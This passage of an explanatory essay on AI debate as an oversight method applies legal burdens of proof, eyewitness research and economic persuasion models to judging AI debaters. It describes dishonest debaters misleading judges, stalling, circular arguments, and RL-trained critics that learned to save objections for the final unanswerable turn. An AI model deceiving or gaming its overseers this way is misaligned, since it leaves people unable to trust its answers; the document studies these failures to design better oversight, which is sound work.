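Carneades also discards doubt at each step. In the civil case, the jury finds self-defence as well supported as its denial, but the defence fails and then has no effect on the claim about the killing. Some logicians object that an unresolved argument should still weaken the conclusions it bears on. Gordon and colleagues reply that the party with the burden has failed to meet it. That makes sense when a court needs a definite outcome, but an AI developer may also want to know how close the judge came to the opposite verdict, which the judge can show by reporting a probability.

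### Using a contradiction to discredit or to prove

Courts have had to decide what a witness's contradiction is evidence of. Suppose a clerk testifies that the auditor finished the report in March, but last year the clerk told a colleague that it was June. A lawyer can use the earlier remark to impeach the clerk, or attack the clerk's credibility. If the remark is admitted only for that purpose, the jury may disbelieve the testimony about March, but it has no evidence for June. The court may instead let the jury treat the remark as proof that the auditor finished in June.

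The difference can decide a case. If the lawyer's client has to prove the June date and has no other evidence, impeaching the clerk does not meet the burden of production, however badly the clerk performs, and the judge may keep the issue from the jury. If the remark counts as proof, the jury has some evidence to weigh, although it comes from a witness just shown to be inconsistent.

American law long restricted the second use. At common law, an earlier inconsistent statement could only discredit the witness. The Supreme Court proposed in 1972 to let such statements count as proof whenever the witness was in court for cross-examination, but Congress confined this to statements the witness had made under oath at a formal proceeding, which excluded a remark to a colleague. AAJ's *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024), an information sheet from an association of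 trial lawyers, describes this condition and a proposal to remove it.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted the change on 8 April, and it takes effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress legislates to stop it. It applies to new cases and, where "just and practicable", to cases already under way. Under the amended Rule 801(d)(1)(A), a witness's earlier statement is not barred as hearsay if it "is inconsistent with the declarant's testimony" and the witness testifies and is subject to cross-examination about it. The clerk's remark to a colleague can therefore count as evidence for June.

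The rules committee rejects the reasons for the old restriction in its note on the proposal, published by U.S. Courts. It sees no reason to think that an unrecorded contradictory remark is harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact, and judges can consider any difficulty of proof when deciding whether to admit the remark. The change also removes the need for a confusing instruction that jurors may use a statement to judge the witness's credibility but not as evidence of what happened.

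A second rule, Rule 613(b), governs when a lawyer can bring in outside evidence of the earlier statement, such as the colleague's testimony. Unless the court orders otherwise, the lawyer must wait until the witness has had a chance to explain or deny the statement. The other side must also have a chance to question the witness about it. North Dakota Courts, which copied the requirement into their own rules in 2026, date the federal version to 1 December 2024. Crushendo's *FRE 613 Prior Statements*, a study guide current through 5 November 2026, gives the same requirement and explains that the witness's chance to explain or deny the statement could previously come at any time.

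In an AI debate, asking a debater to explain conflicting statements before the judge evaluates them would let an honest debater clear up an ambiguous word. It would also give a dishonest debater warning and a chance to prepare an excuse. In court, Rule 613 reduces this risk by letting a lawyer question a witness about an earlier statement without first showing it to them, though opposing counsel can ask to see it. The lawyer can then get the witness to commit to a detailed account before revealing the conflict.

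### Are inconsistent witnesses inaccurate?

Impeachment assumes that a witness who contradicts themselves on one point is less reliable on others. *The Relation between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, 2009) contrasted this assumption with what psychologists know about memory. *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (Krix, Sauerland and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the two views. In the courtroom view, memories only fade, so changes and late additions suggest that a witness is unreliable. The cognitive view holds that people remember the parts of an event largely independently and that different questions bring back different parts. On this view, a mistake about a thief's hair is weak evidence that the witness is wrong about the theft.

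Krix and colleagues tested these ideas with 84 German police students, who watched a two-minute film of someone stealing a wallet. About half an hour later, each student wrote a free account or completed a structured questionnaire designed to help recall. A week later, they all completed the questionnaire. The researchers checked both statements against a list of 685 details. They also showed the film to 81 experienced Dutch detectives and asked them to estimate how accurate the witnesses had been.

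| Type of detail | Actual accuracy | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| In both statements, without conflict | 92% | 55% |
| Only in the first statement | 86% | 38% |
| Only in the second statement | 86% | 29% |
| Contradicts the first statement | 40% | 25% |

The detectives underestimated the accuracy of every kind of detail, most of all new ones. They expected details missing from the first statement to be almost as unreliable as contradictions, but these details were more than twice as accurate, and every witness produced some. Nearly half the detectives explained their low estimate by suggesting that outside influences, such as other witnesses or the media, had contaminated the witness's memory.

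Contradictory details have low accuracy partly because two conflicting answers cannot both be right. If a witness first says that the thief was blond and later says brown-haired, at most one answer is right, so the average accuracy of the two cannot exceed 50 per cent. The researchers scored only the second answer, which could have been right more than half the time if the witnesses had been correcting their mistakes, but it was right only 40 per cent of the time. A judge should therefore not assume that the latest version is the corrected one. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* (2023) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, in which contradictory details were 49 per cent accurate and consistent details were 95 per cent accurate.

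The effect on the rest of the testimony is much smaller. Among the German students, the number of contradictions had a correlation of −0.50 with the accuracy of the whole second statement. (At −1, accuracy would fall in exact proportion to the number of contradictions, and at 0 there would be no linear relationship.) Part of this correlation arises because the contradicted details are themselves often wrong. When the researchers left those details out, the correlation fell to −0.32, which means contradictions accounted for roughly a tenth (0.32 squared) of the variation in the accuracy of the remaining details. The number of new details had no relationship with accuracy.

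*Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) found a weaker link for the testimony as a whole. Witnesses saw a film of a robbery and gave two interviews two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than a tenth of the variation in overall accuracy, although the number of contradictions and the level of general agreement together predicted accuracy better than either alone. Accuracy about one aspect of the robbery did not predict accuracy about the others. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* (2013) also describes accuracy and consistency as not strongly related.

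These results give a judge good reason to doubt both versions of a contradicted detail, but only some reason to be slightly more cautious about the rest of the testimony. The weak link between contradictions and other mistakes may come from witnesses who guess readily, since guessing produces both.

In *Effects of Inconsistencies in Eyewitness Testimony on Mock-Juror Decision Making* (1996), mock jurors watched one of four versions of a videotaped trial that depended on an eyewitness. The witness was consistent, added new information in court, contradicted an earlier statement, or contradicted themselves in court. Those who saw inconsistent testimony thought less of the witness and were less likely to convict. If the judge in an AI debate reacts the same way, training will reward debaters for finding small slips that have little bearing on the question.

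Looking for contradictions also misses most mistakes. Only 3.4 per cent of the details in Krix and colleagues' second interviews contradicted the first. For a second statement of 120 details, their averages imply about four contradictions, and the second version would be wrong in two or three of them. The same statement would also contain about seven errors repeated from the first and about five in new details. An opponent who only compared the two statements could not detect those twelve errors. Finding them would take an external critique, based on a video recording or another witness.

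AI debate differs from these experiments in two ways that make contradictions more informative. First, the witnesses were trying to tell the truth, whereas a dishonest debater has to maintain a false account. Even when someone is lying, though, *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* reports that the type of inconsistency is a better sign of deception than inconsistency itself. Second, a witness's details are mostly separate observations, but the steps of an argument depend on one another. If Alice uses the March date to show that the company knew about a loss in April, a contradiction about the date undermines that conclusion. The judge can therefore check which of Alice's other claims rely on the contradicted one, which is a better guide than trusting her less in general.

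### Policy debate and its rules

Policy debate is a competitive format in American schools and universities. One team of two (the affirmative) argues for a proposed policy, and another (the negative) argues against it. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post by a former high-school debater, explains that each speaker gives a long opening speech, called a constructive, and a shorter rebuttal. After each constructive, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes.

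The affirmative has the burden of proving its case. By convention, the negative also has presumption in its favour, which means that it wins by default if the judge sees no good reason to change the existing policy. The rule is less clear when the negative proposes a change of its own, and debaters argue about who should then have presumption.

Another convention treats an argument that a team fails to answer, or "drops", as conceded for the rest of the debate. The judge usually accepts the dropped argument without asking whether it is true. This resembles Mackenzie's principle that silence means consent. Gordon and colleagues note that Dutch civil courts must similarly accept supported factual claims that the other party does not question. The convention saves the judge from assessing arguments alone, but it also rewards a team for making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer.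 Many policy debaters speak at around 300 words a minute, and the post's author wonders whether AI debaters with a limited number of tokens (the units of text that a model produces) would start to use compressed, inhuman language for the same reason. Irving and colleagues' game removes much of this incentive by following a single line of argument.

In the rebuttals, debaters may only develop or answer arguments from the constructives, and judges should ignore anything new in the final speech. The affirmative speaks first in the constructives, but the negative speaks first in the rebuttals, so the affirmative also speaks last. This order gives the negative two speeches in a row. In the high-school format, an affirmative speaker then has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes of negative argument, though both teams have the same total time.

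The post recommends this structure to address a problem that researchers at MATS, an AI safety training programme, found in their own AI debates. In their proposer–critic format, critics trained by reinforcement learning began saving their best objection for the final turn, when nobody could reply. A ban on late arguments would make the objection worthless in the final turn, and a last speech for the proposer would allow a reply to any objections that remained. The post also recommends cross-examination to expose errors and bad citations, and suggests using separate models for the different speakers and repeating debates with the sides swapped. It offers no experimental results.

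### Objections to borrowing the rules

Two former competitive debaters who work on AI debate replied that human formats teach more about how debate fails than about how to make it work. One of them, David Africa, pointed out that debaters learn to speak very fast and to misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward these habits. Africa had seen something similar in a few experiments with AI debaters. Ethan Elasky, who worked on *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, wrote that the formats under the most competitive pressure had lost nearly all their rules except for two named sides, time limits and an announced topic, which the debaters often did not discuss. The post's author agreed that the plans and counterplans in policy debate are "ridiculous", but considered this normal for a game and thought the rules could still be useful.

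This objection is most convincing against rules that exist only because judges choose to follow them. If judges can vote for a debater who persuades them that presumption does not apply, debaters will spend their time arguing about presumption. The objection is less convincing against a rule that a program can enforce, such as the order of speeches. A ban on new arguments falls between the two, because a judge can check the transcript for violations without knowing the subject but still has to decide whether a reworded objection counts as new.

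Africa's second objection concerns self-play, in which a model improves by debating against copies of itself. Extra roles and rules make the two sides less alike, so the game is harder to analyse mathematically and the benefit of self-play may be weaker. Africa concluded that any addition would need a strong justification. This is a strong objection to copying a format with four speakers who each have a different job. It is a weaker objection to a ban on late arguments, which can apply equally to both debaters, and it has less force in the proposer–critic format, which is already asymmetric. The post's author accepted that self-play could go wrong in such a format and suggested measuring it alongside a simpler one.

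Elasky raised a more basic difference. Human debaters have to set out their whole case in the constructives, while theorists of AI debate want to explore arguments too large for anyone to write out. If each side had to present everything at the start, debate could handle only problems in the class MA, in which a judge can quickly check a complete proof using random choices. Elasky credits this point to the researcher Beth Barnes, who added that early AI debates might take this form in practice. A complete ban on new claims would prevent the debate over the count of primes, because Alice cannot list the figures for every part of the range in advance and has to make new claims whenever Bob picks the half he disputes.

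Elasky therefore suggested a narrower rule for debates in free text. A debater must make each argument in their first speech unless it responds directly to something new. If Alice relied on the covering letter from the beginning, Bob could not wait until his last speech to call it a fake. If she produced a second letter halfway through, he could attack that one when it appeared. Another suggestion was to let either debater give up some of their reward for an extra round, so that Alice could answer a false objection made at the last moment. If both debaters spoke simultaneously, neither would see the other's speech first, though both could still save arguments for the end.

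These solutions treat a late but correct objection differently. Suppose Bob notices only in his final speech that the covering letter is a forgery. Under a ban, the judge has to ignore the objection and may accept a false answer. That risk may be acceptable in training, because Bob learns to raise such objections earlier. It is harder to justify when someone is about to act on the answer. An extra round then lets the judge hear both the objection and Alice's reply.

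## Models of incentives: which judging rules reward the true side

A debater that gains only by winning will say whatever the rules reward. Economists have studied this problem using games in which two informed advocates try to persuade a judge who knows less than they do, and AI researchers have since built similar models of debate. The modeller decides what the advocates know and can prove, works out their best strategies, and calculates how often the judge errs. The modeller can then change only the burden of proof and compare the results, which is impossible with real trials.

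### What silence tells the judge

In most of these games, advocates can hide evidence but cannot forge it. If the judge knows that both sides have all the evidence, hiding it achieves nothing. Every piece helps one side or the other, so the side it helps will present it, and the judge can count a missing piece against the side it might have helped. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) credits this argument to the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. The argument fails when an advocate might not have the evidence, because the judge then cannot tell ignorance from concealment.

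Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, models an arbitrator who has to decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff. As Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) summarize the game in *Debates and Decisions*, there are several possible amounts, and for each one a party may or may not learn whether the true debt is above or below it. Both parties submit evidence at the same time, and each submits only what helps its own case. The arbitrator then tries to choose an amount as close as possible to the true debt. Shin found that the arbitrator can use a simple rule, adjusting the probability of each amount for how well informed each party is likely to be.

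A case with two possible outcomes shows which way the adjustment goes. Alice says the auditor finished in March, Bob says June, and the judge starts with even odds. Alice has an 80 per cent chance of finding proof if March is right, and Bob has a 50 per cent chance if June is right. Neither produces proof. The chance of this happening is 20 per cent if March is right and 50 per cent if June is right, so the probability of March falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent, and the judge should rule for Bob. The better-informed debater therefore bears the burden of proof, because that debater's silence is stronger evidence against their claim.

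Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, reaches a similar result for litigants who can secretly consult experts. If the judge believes that only one litigant consulted an expert and neither presents any evidence, the judge's opinion moves against that litigant. If both consulted equally good experts, the two silences cancel out and the judge keeps their initial opinion. Many AI debates resemble the second case because both debaters are copies of one model. Their silence gives the judge no reason to prefer either side, so the designer has to choose the default verdict on other grounds, such as the harm each kind of error would do.

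*The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) models two advocates who pay to provide information to a voter, and finds that the best burden of proof for a court favours the advocate who has to pay more. In AI debate, a critic that needs an hour of computation to check a citation should therefore have a lighter burden than a proposer that can produce the source at once.

The burden of proof can also determine whether silence is informative. Demougin and Fluet describe a patient who sues a doctor with only limited evidence of negligence. If the court will rule for the patient unless the doctor answers, a careful doctor has good reason to produce the records. A doctor who stays silent probably has no helpful records, so the court is right to rule for the patient. But if the court will rule for the doctor on such limited evidence, even a careful doctor won't bother to answer. The doctor's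 silence is then uninformative, so the court is right to find the patient's evidence insufficient.

Each of these expectations is self-fulfilling, so a court can get stuck with the worse one. Putting the burden on the doctor leads to the first outcome. Similarly, Bob's failure to answer an argument in an AI debate is evidence for that argument only if he could lose the debate by not answering. As an alternative to a fixed rule, Demougin and Fluet propose that the judge announce during the proceedings how the case will end if nobody adds anything. An AI judge could easily do this after every turn.

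Shin (1998) argues in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* that the main advantage of having opposed advocates is this ability to assign the burden of proof. An arbitrator who investigates alone does worse than one who hears both parties, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties. If the result carries over to AI debate, part of the benefit of adding an opponent depends on a well-chosen burden of proof.

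### Five facts and time to hear two

Glazer and Rubinstein ask how a judge should decide when a debate is too short to cover everything. In their model, five equally important facts each favour either Alice or Bob, independently of one another, which gives 32 possible combinations. The debater favoured by at least three facts should win. Both debaters know all five facts, but the judge knows none and has time to hear only two. Debaters cannot lie, and they can present only facts that favour them.

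If Alice speaks alone and wins by presenting any two facts, she wins wrongly in all ten combinations in which she has exactly two. The judge can reduce these errors by numbering the facts and requiring her to present either two from 1, 2 and 3 or both 4 and 5. If she has three facts, at least two must be in the same group, so she still wins whenever she should, and she wins wrongly in only four combinations.

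If Alice presents one fact and Bob replies with another, the lowest possible number of errors is three. One rule that achieves this is:

| Alice presents | Bob wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

Alice wins wrongly when she has only facts 1 and 2, because she presents fact 1 and Bob doesn't have fact 2. She also wins wrongly when she has only facts 3 and 4. Bob wins wrongly when Alice has facts 1, 3 and 5, since he can answer any of them with fact 2 or fact 4.

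The rule treats facts differently even when they are equally important. Bob loses if he replies to fact 1 with fact 3, or to fact 3 with fact 1, because his choice of reply is itself evidence. He knows that the rule accepts only fact 2 as an answer to fact 1, so if he offers fact 3, the judge can infer that fact 2 favours Alice. Alice then has two facts to Bob's one, with two still unknown. At least one of those two favours her in three of the four possible cases, so a verdict for Alice has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

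People seem to make similar inferences. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv which city they would cite to counter evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok, if they had equally good evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21 per cent chose any other city. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78 per cent of another group of 62 chose Brussels. A reply about a distant city may suggest that the speaker lacked evidence from a nearby one.

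But a judge needs a rule that people can remember and state in ordinary language. In the cities example, a natural rule is that Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule produces seven errors, while a judge who listens to Alice alone and requires two cities from the same group makes only four. Adding an opponent can therefore make the judge less accurate if the judge uses a poor rule for evaluating replies.

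The table compares the rules.

| Procedure | Wrong verdicts in 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| Alice presents any two facts | 10 |
| Alice presents two facts with consecutive numbers | 5 |
| Alice presents two facts from the same group | 4 |
| Both present one fact at the same time (best rule) | 5 |
| Alice presents one fact and Bob replies (best rule) | 3 |
| Alice claims three facts and Bob tries to refute one | 0 |

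In the last procedure, Alice names three facts that she says favour her, without having to prove any of them. Bob wins if he can show that one of the three favours him. If Alice has three facts in her favour, he can't do this. If she doesn't, at least one claim on her list is false, and he proves it. The judge makes no errors and never has to check more than one fact.

Glazer and Rubinstein mention this procedure only briefly because they are interested in how arguments compare with counterarguments. But of the six, it is the closest to AI debate as Irving and colleagues designed it, in which one exposed flaw defeats a whole case. Alice bears the burden of persuasion on all three claims, Bob bears the burden of producing a refutation, and Alice wins by default if he fails. The procedure relies completely on external critique. Its perfect score depends on Bob knowing all five facts and being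 able to prove any that favours him. If he cannot find the false claim, the default verdict rewards Alice for lying.

Defaults can also cause trouble in other models. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* analyses debates over several issues, where arguments against an option affect the outcome more than arguments for one. The existing policy wins even though some objections apply equally to it and to a complete reform.

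### When feature debate finds the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model specifically for AI debate. In their "feature debate", a long list of features describes the world, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters know every feature. Each states a numerical answer, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N features. The judge updates their belief about the answer after each feature is revealed. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, and the size of the reward depends on how much closer it is.

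The judge calculates probabilities perfectly but treats the features as if nobody had selected them strategically. Unlike the judge in the five-fact game, this judge infers nothing from what a debater leaves out. Debaters in the model don't lie about features, because the judge can verify one feature per debate and an opponent would direct the judge to any false claim.

If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. If it depends on N + 1, the judge can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that are difficult for debate.

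Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a machine is safe only if all ten of its parts work, and they do. The judge thinks each part has an even chance of working. Alice, who argues that the machine is safe, has three turns, enough to show that three parts work. Bob, who argues that it is unsafe, uses his turns to discuss only the colour of its paint. Seven parts remain unknown, so the judge gives Alice's answer a probability of only 1/2⁷, or 1 in 128, and Bob wins without identifying a fault.

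A different burden of proof would solve this. If Alice could claim that all ten parts work and Bob then had to name a broken one, he would be unable to. In feature debate she cannot make such a claim, because debaters can only reveal individual features.

Other questions make the judge's opinion unstable. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of six switches are on. The judge thinks each switch has only a 1 per cent chance of being on, but all six are. The judge initially gives "odd" a probability of about 6 per cent. This rises to 95 per cent when a debater reveals that one switch is on, falls to 4 per cent after the second, and rises to 97 per cent after the third. Because the judge is confident throughout but changes sides after each reveal, the judge's confidence here is no reason to stop the debate.

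The third problem is stalling. Bob points out a flaw that looks fatal to Alice's case, but she can reveal a second fact that fully explains it away. Before Bob spoke, the flaw and its explanation were equally unlikely, so neither affected the judge's opinion. Now Alice has to use a turn to explain. Stalling is worse when each flaw takes several turns to answer. If Alice has ten turns and Bob raises three flaws that each take three turns to explain, she has one turn left for her own argument. Policy debaters who make more arguments than their opponents can answer exploit the same imbalance.

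Confusing or delaying the judge works in these examples because the debate ends before the honest debater can finish. Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting some of these failures by repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed. If the judge's final belief is 0.2 in one order and 0.8 in the other, at least one of these beliefs must be 0.3 or more away from the truth. A large difference therefore signals an error, but the judge can also be wrong when the difference is small. In the debate about the ten parts, for example, Bob wins whoever speaks first.

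Feature debate works better when each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently. The judge can then multiply the odds by the strength of each piece, and speaking order makes no difference. Each debater's best strategy is to present their strongest evidence. Suppose Alice has two pieces that each multiply the odds in her favour by 4, and five that each multiply them by 2. Bob has one piece that multiplies the odds in his favour by 8 and one that multiplies them by 4. With even odds at the start and two turns each, Alice's evidence multiplies the odds in her favour by 16 and Bob's multiplies the odds in his by 32, so the judge gives Alice's answer a probability of one third. All the evidence together would give it 16/17, or about 94 per cent. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong pieces of evidence over a side with many weaker ones.

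If debaters present their strongest evidence first, the judge can also tell when to stop. A debater whose last piece of evidence doubled the odds can at most double them again on each remaining turn. With three turns left, that debater can increase the odds at most eightfold. If that would not change the winner, the judge can end the debate.

Real debaters can make broad claims as well as reveal details. Kovařík and Carey consider this critical to debate's success because broad claims commit debaters to a position, and they expect consistency to favour those who describe the world accurately. They leave broad claims for future work, so their results do not show how much weight a judge should give a contradiction.

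### How sure the judge should be

The judge first needs a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that a proposed answer is correct, C_FA the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the answer has an average cost of (1 − p)C_FA, because the answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. Rejecting it has an average cost of pC_FR. The judge should accept when rejecting would cost more:

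pC_FR > (1 − p)C_FA, or p > C_FA/(C_FA + C_FR).

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, as in civil cases. If a false acceptance is nine times as harmful as a false rejection, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. For example, if 100 answers each have an 80 per cent chance of being correct and a false rejection does one unit of harm, accepting them all leads to 20 false acceptances and 180 units of harm. Rejecting them all leads to 80 false rejections and 80 units of harm. Rejecting them does less harm even though most of the answers are correct.

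The threshold also determines who wins a tie. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that with a threshold of 50 per cent, the defendant wins if the court thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

A high threshold makes sense only if the judge can reject an answer without accepting another. In a proposer–critic debate, the judge can reject Alice's solution and leave the problem unsolved, but in a debate between two rival answers, a judge who must name a winner can reject Alice's answer only by accepting Bob's. If accepting either wrong answer does the same harm, that judge should choose the answer more likely to be correct. A designer who wants a 0.9 threshold in a two-answer debate therefore has to let the judge reject both answers.

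### What a contradiction is worth

Now suppose one debater is honest, the other is dishonest, and the judge initially has no idea which is which. Opponents catch dishonest debaters in a contradiction in 40 per cent of debates and honest ones in 10 per cent. Whether one debater is caught doesn't affect the chance that the other is. In one debate, Bob catches Alice in a contradiction, but she doesn't catch him in one.

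If Alice is the dishonest debater, the chance that she slips and Bob does not is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If Bob is the dishonest debater, the chance of the same outcome is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The first chance is six times the second, so the probability that Alice is the dishonest debater is 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

This is strong evidence, but not enough for a judge who needs to be 90 per cent sure. The judge could be that sure only if honest debaters contradicted themselves in no more than about 7 per cent of debates. If they do so in 30 per cent, the comparison becomes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 against 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the probability that Alice is dishonest falls to 0.28/0.46, or about 61 per cent. A contradiction's value as evidence therefore depends heavily on how often honest debaters make mistakes.

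Many debates also give the judge no such evidence. With slip rates of 40 and 10 per cent, exactly one debater contradicts itself in 42 per cent of debates, both do in 4 per cent, and neither does in 54 per cent. A judge who votes against the only debater to slip, and flips a coin in all other cases, identifies the honest debater 65 per cent of the time. With rates of 40 and 30 per cent, this falls to 55 per cent. Under these assumptions, internal critique can add useful evidence, but a judge who used nothing else would often be guessing.

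A judge who correctly identifies the dishonest debater may still not know the right answer. That debater's answer is wrong by definition, but the honest debater's answer may be wrong too, in which case the starting assumption that one debater is defending the truth is false.

### Three judging rules and how they fail

Abram Demski's *How should AI debate be judged?* examines whether particular judging rules would teach debaters to argue well. A rule has to reward honesty once the debaters are fully trained, and improvement while they are still bad at debating. Demski's test case is summing a long list of numbers. The human judge can add only two numbers at a time, so the debaters have to keep halving the list and stating the sum of each half, as in the count of primes.

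The simplest rule is to vote for the answer that seems more likely to be true. Early in training, neither debater is reliable. If Bob catches Alice in a lie about the left half of the list, the judge learns that her claim was false but has little reason to believe Bob's total. Splitting the list doesn't help Bob either, because the judge has no reason to trust his figures for the halves. Even at the end of the debate, the judge has checked only one small sum and must take the rest on trust.

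Late in training, the judge may trust the debaters too much. In Demski's version of the game, Alice answers first and can choose the best answer, which leaves Bob with a worse one. A judge who knows this will usually side with Alice whatever Bob says. With the slip rates of 40 and 10 per cent, a judge who starts 95 per cent sure that Alice is the honest debater, and then sees her contradict herself while Bob does not, is still 76 per cent sure. The judge still votes for Alice, so she is not penalised for contradicting herself.

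Demougin and Fluet offer a way out of this problem by looking for the negligence rule that gives people the strongest incentive to take care, rather than the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Under the rule they find, a court holds a defendant liable when the evidence would be more likely if the defendant had been careless than if they had been careful. The court ignores evidence about whether this sort of defendant is usually careful, because a defendant with a good reputation would otherwise have less reason to take care.

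A judge who followed this principle would ignore the fact that first speakers are usually right. Alice would lose, because her contradiction is six times as likely if she is the dishonest debater. This verdict would be wrong in 76 per cent of such cases, but Alice would again have a reason to avoid contradictions. The best rule for training debaters can therefore differ from the best rule for deciding whether to believe them.

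Demski and others in the discussion suggested ways to keep the judge from favouring the first speaker. One was to hide which debater answered first. Demski thought this would mostly solve the problem but worried that debaters might find ways to prove who had answered second. Another was to ask yes-or-no questions and assign each debater a side, so that the first speaker would not automatically have the better answer. The drawback is that the best answer to a complicated question is often "it depends".

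Under the second rule, a convention from competitive debate, an unanswered claim counts as true, and a refuted claim counts as false unless somebody refutes the refutation. This removes the need to trust either debater, but it rewards whoever speaks last. Demski calls it a terrible rule and doesn't analyse it further.

Under the third rule, the first debater to say something the judge recognizes as false loses. The opponent can help the judge recognize the falsehood, but unanswered claims don't automatically count as true. If nobody says anything recognizably false, the judge votes for the likelier answer. At first Demski expected this rule to make debaters honest for longer and longer, since the first to lie would lose.

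An imaginary debate about the list of numbers shows why it fails. The first AI claims that the total is 92 and refuses to explain. The second says that the total is 91, with 50 in the first half and 41 in the second. The first accuses the second of lying but won't say which figure is wrong, pointing out that the judge already trusts first speakers and that more detail would only give the second AI something to attack. The second objects that the game cannot work unless both break down their claims, but no rule requires them to do so, and the first AI wins.

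The rule fails because it penalizes falsehood but imposes no burden of production, so debaters take a risk when they explain an answer but not when they merely assert it. In Walton and Krabbe's permissive persuasion dialogue, the second AI could have challenged the total, and the first would have had to argue for it or withdraw it.

### Crediting claims that nobody challenges

Christiano replied to Demski that the judge should assume that each unchallenged claim could have survived a challenge in the time remaining. In the debate about the list, the second AI has supported its total with two figures, and the first AI has challenged neither specifically. The judge should therefore assume that both figures are defensible. Since 50 and 41 make 91, the second AI wins. If the first AI challenges a figure, the debaters spend the remaining time on that half of the list, and the winner of this narrower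 dispute wins the whole debate. Proofs about recursive debates formalize this step.

This avoids the main flaw in the competitive-debate rule, because credit depends on how much time is left. If a claim made with ten turns to go is never challenged, the opponent had time to attack it and chose not to. The judge has to evaluate a claim made in the final turn directly, because the opponent had no chance to reply. Demski was still concerned that debaters who know when the debate will end could make weaker and weaker claims as the end approached, and suggested ending it at random. If every statement had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, a debater would always face a 90 per cent chance of a reply.

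The assumption also depends on a capable opponent. Early in training, the second AI might invent its figures for the two halves and win because the first has not yet learned to check them. Christiano expected this to correct itself as debaters learned to challenge false explanations. Even after training, the judge can conclude only that neither debater expected to gain much by continuing the dispute. How much the judge can infer from this about the truth of an answer is, in Christiano's words, "basically the open research question".

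Demski also pointed out that a dishonest debater could give a circular argument too long for the debate to uncover, or a chain of reasons whose flaw lies too deep to reach in time. Christiano answered that the judge should become less certain as time runs out. If Alice supports a claim with two others that the judge cannot evaluate, the judge should remain unsure about all three. This limits how much a circular argument can mislead the judge, but it also weakens honest arguments that are too long to finish.

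### Assuming that one debater is honest

In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. A debater loses if there is compelling evidence that they have lied or been misleading, and the judge accepts any claim both debaters agree on. These rules, developed alongside debates between people, can make judging much easier, because the judge can look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing everything the two sides have said.

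The assumption that at least one debater is honest may be false, since both could be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter once the debaters have learned to play as well as possible. They require only that an honest debater beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

To see why this is enough, suppose that honest debaters win 60 per cent of debates against any dishonest opponent and, by symmetry, 50 per cent against an honest one. If an opponent is dishonest in a fraction q of debates, an honest debater wins

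0.5(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.5 + 0.1q

of them. This is more than half unless q is zero. In a symmetrical game, nobody can win more than half the time against an opponent who is playing as well as possible, so an opponent who ever lies must have a better strategy available. The judge's verdicts in debates between two liars don't appear in the calculation. They could be completely arbitrary, and honesty would still be the best strategy.

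However, these verdicts matter during training. At first, both debaters may be misleading or mistaken in most debates, and both will learn from whatever the judge rewards. If vague debaters are harder to catch than specific ones, training may make both debaters vaguer before either is skilled enough to benefit from honesty. The equilibrium argument shows that honesty would beat vagueness, but not that training would ever lead to honesty. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully resolved how the assumption would affect machine learning.

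The rule that the judge accepts undisputed claims can fail even if both debaters are honest. Two copies of the same model may share a false belief, so one states it sincerely, the other doesn't challenge it, and the judge accepts it. An outside source could expose the error, but an opponent with the same belief has no reason to look for one.

The instruction also makes innocent contradictions more likely to mislead the judge. A judge who assumes that the honest debater never says anything misleading may take any contradiction as proof of dishonesty. In the earlier calculation, this means setting the honest slip rate to zero, so that a debater who slips is dishonest with 100 per cent probability. If honest debaters actually slip in 30 per cent of debates and dishonest ones in 40 per cent, the judge will confidently pick the wrong debater as dishonest in 39 per cent of the debates where only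 one debater contradicts itself. The judge could avoid some of these errors by first asking the debater to explain the contradiction, as American courts do with witnesses, and treating it as evidence of a lie only if the explanation fails.

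## Proofs about cross-examination: when a contradiction can decide a debate

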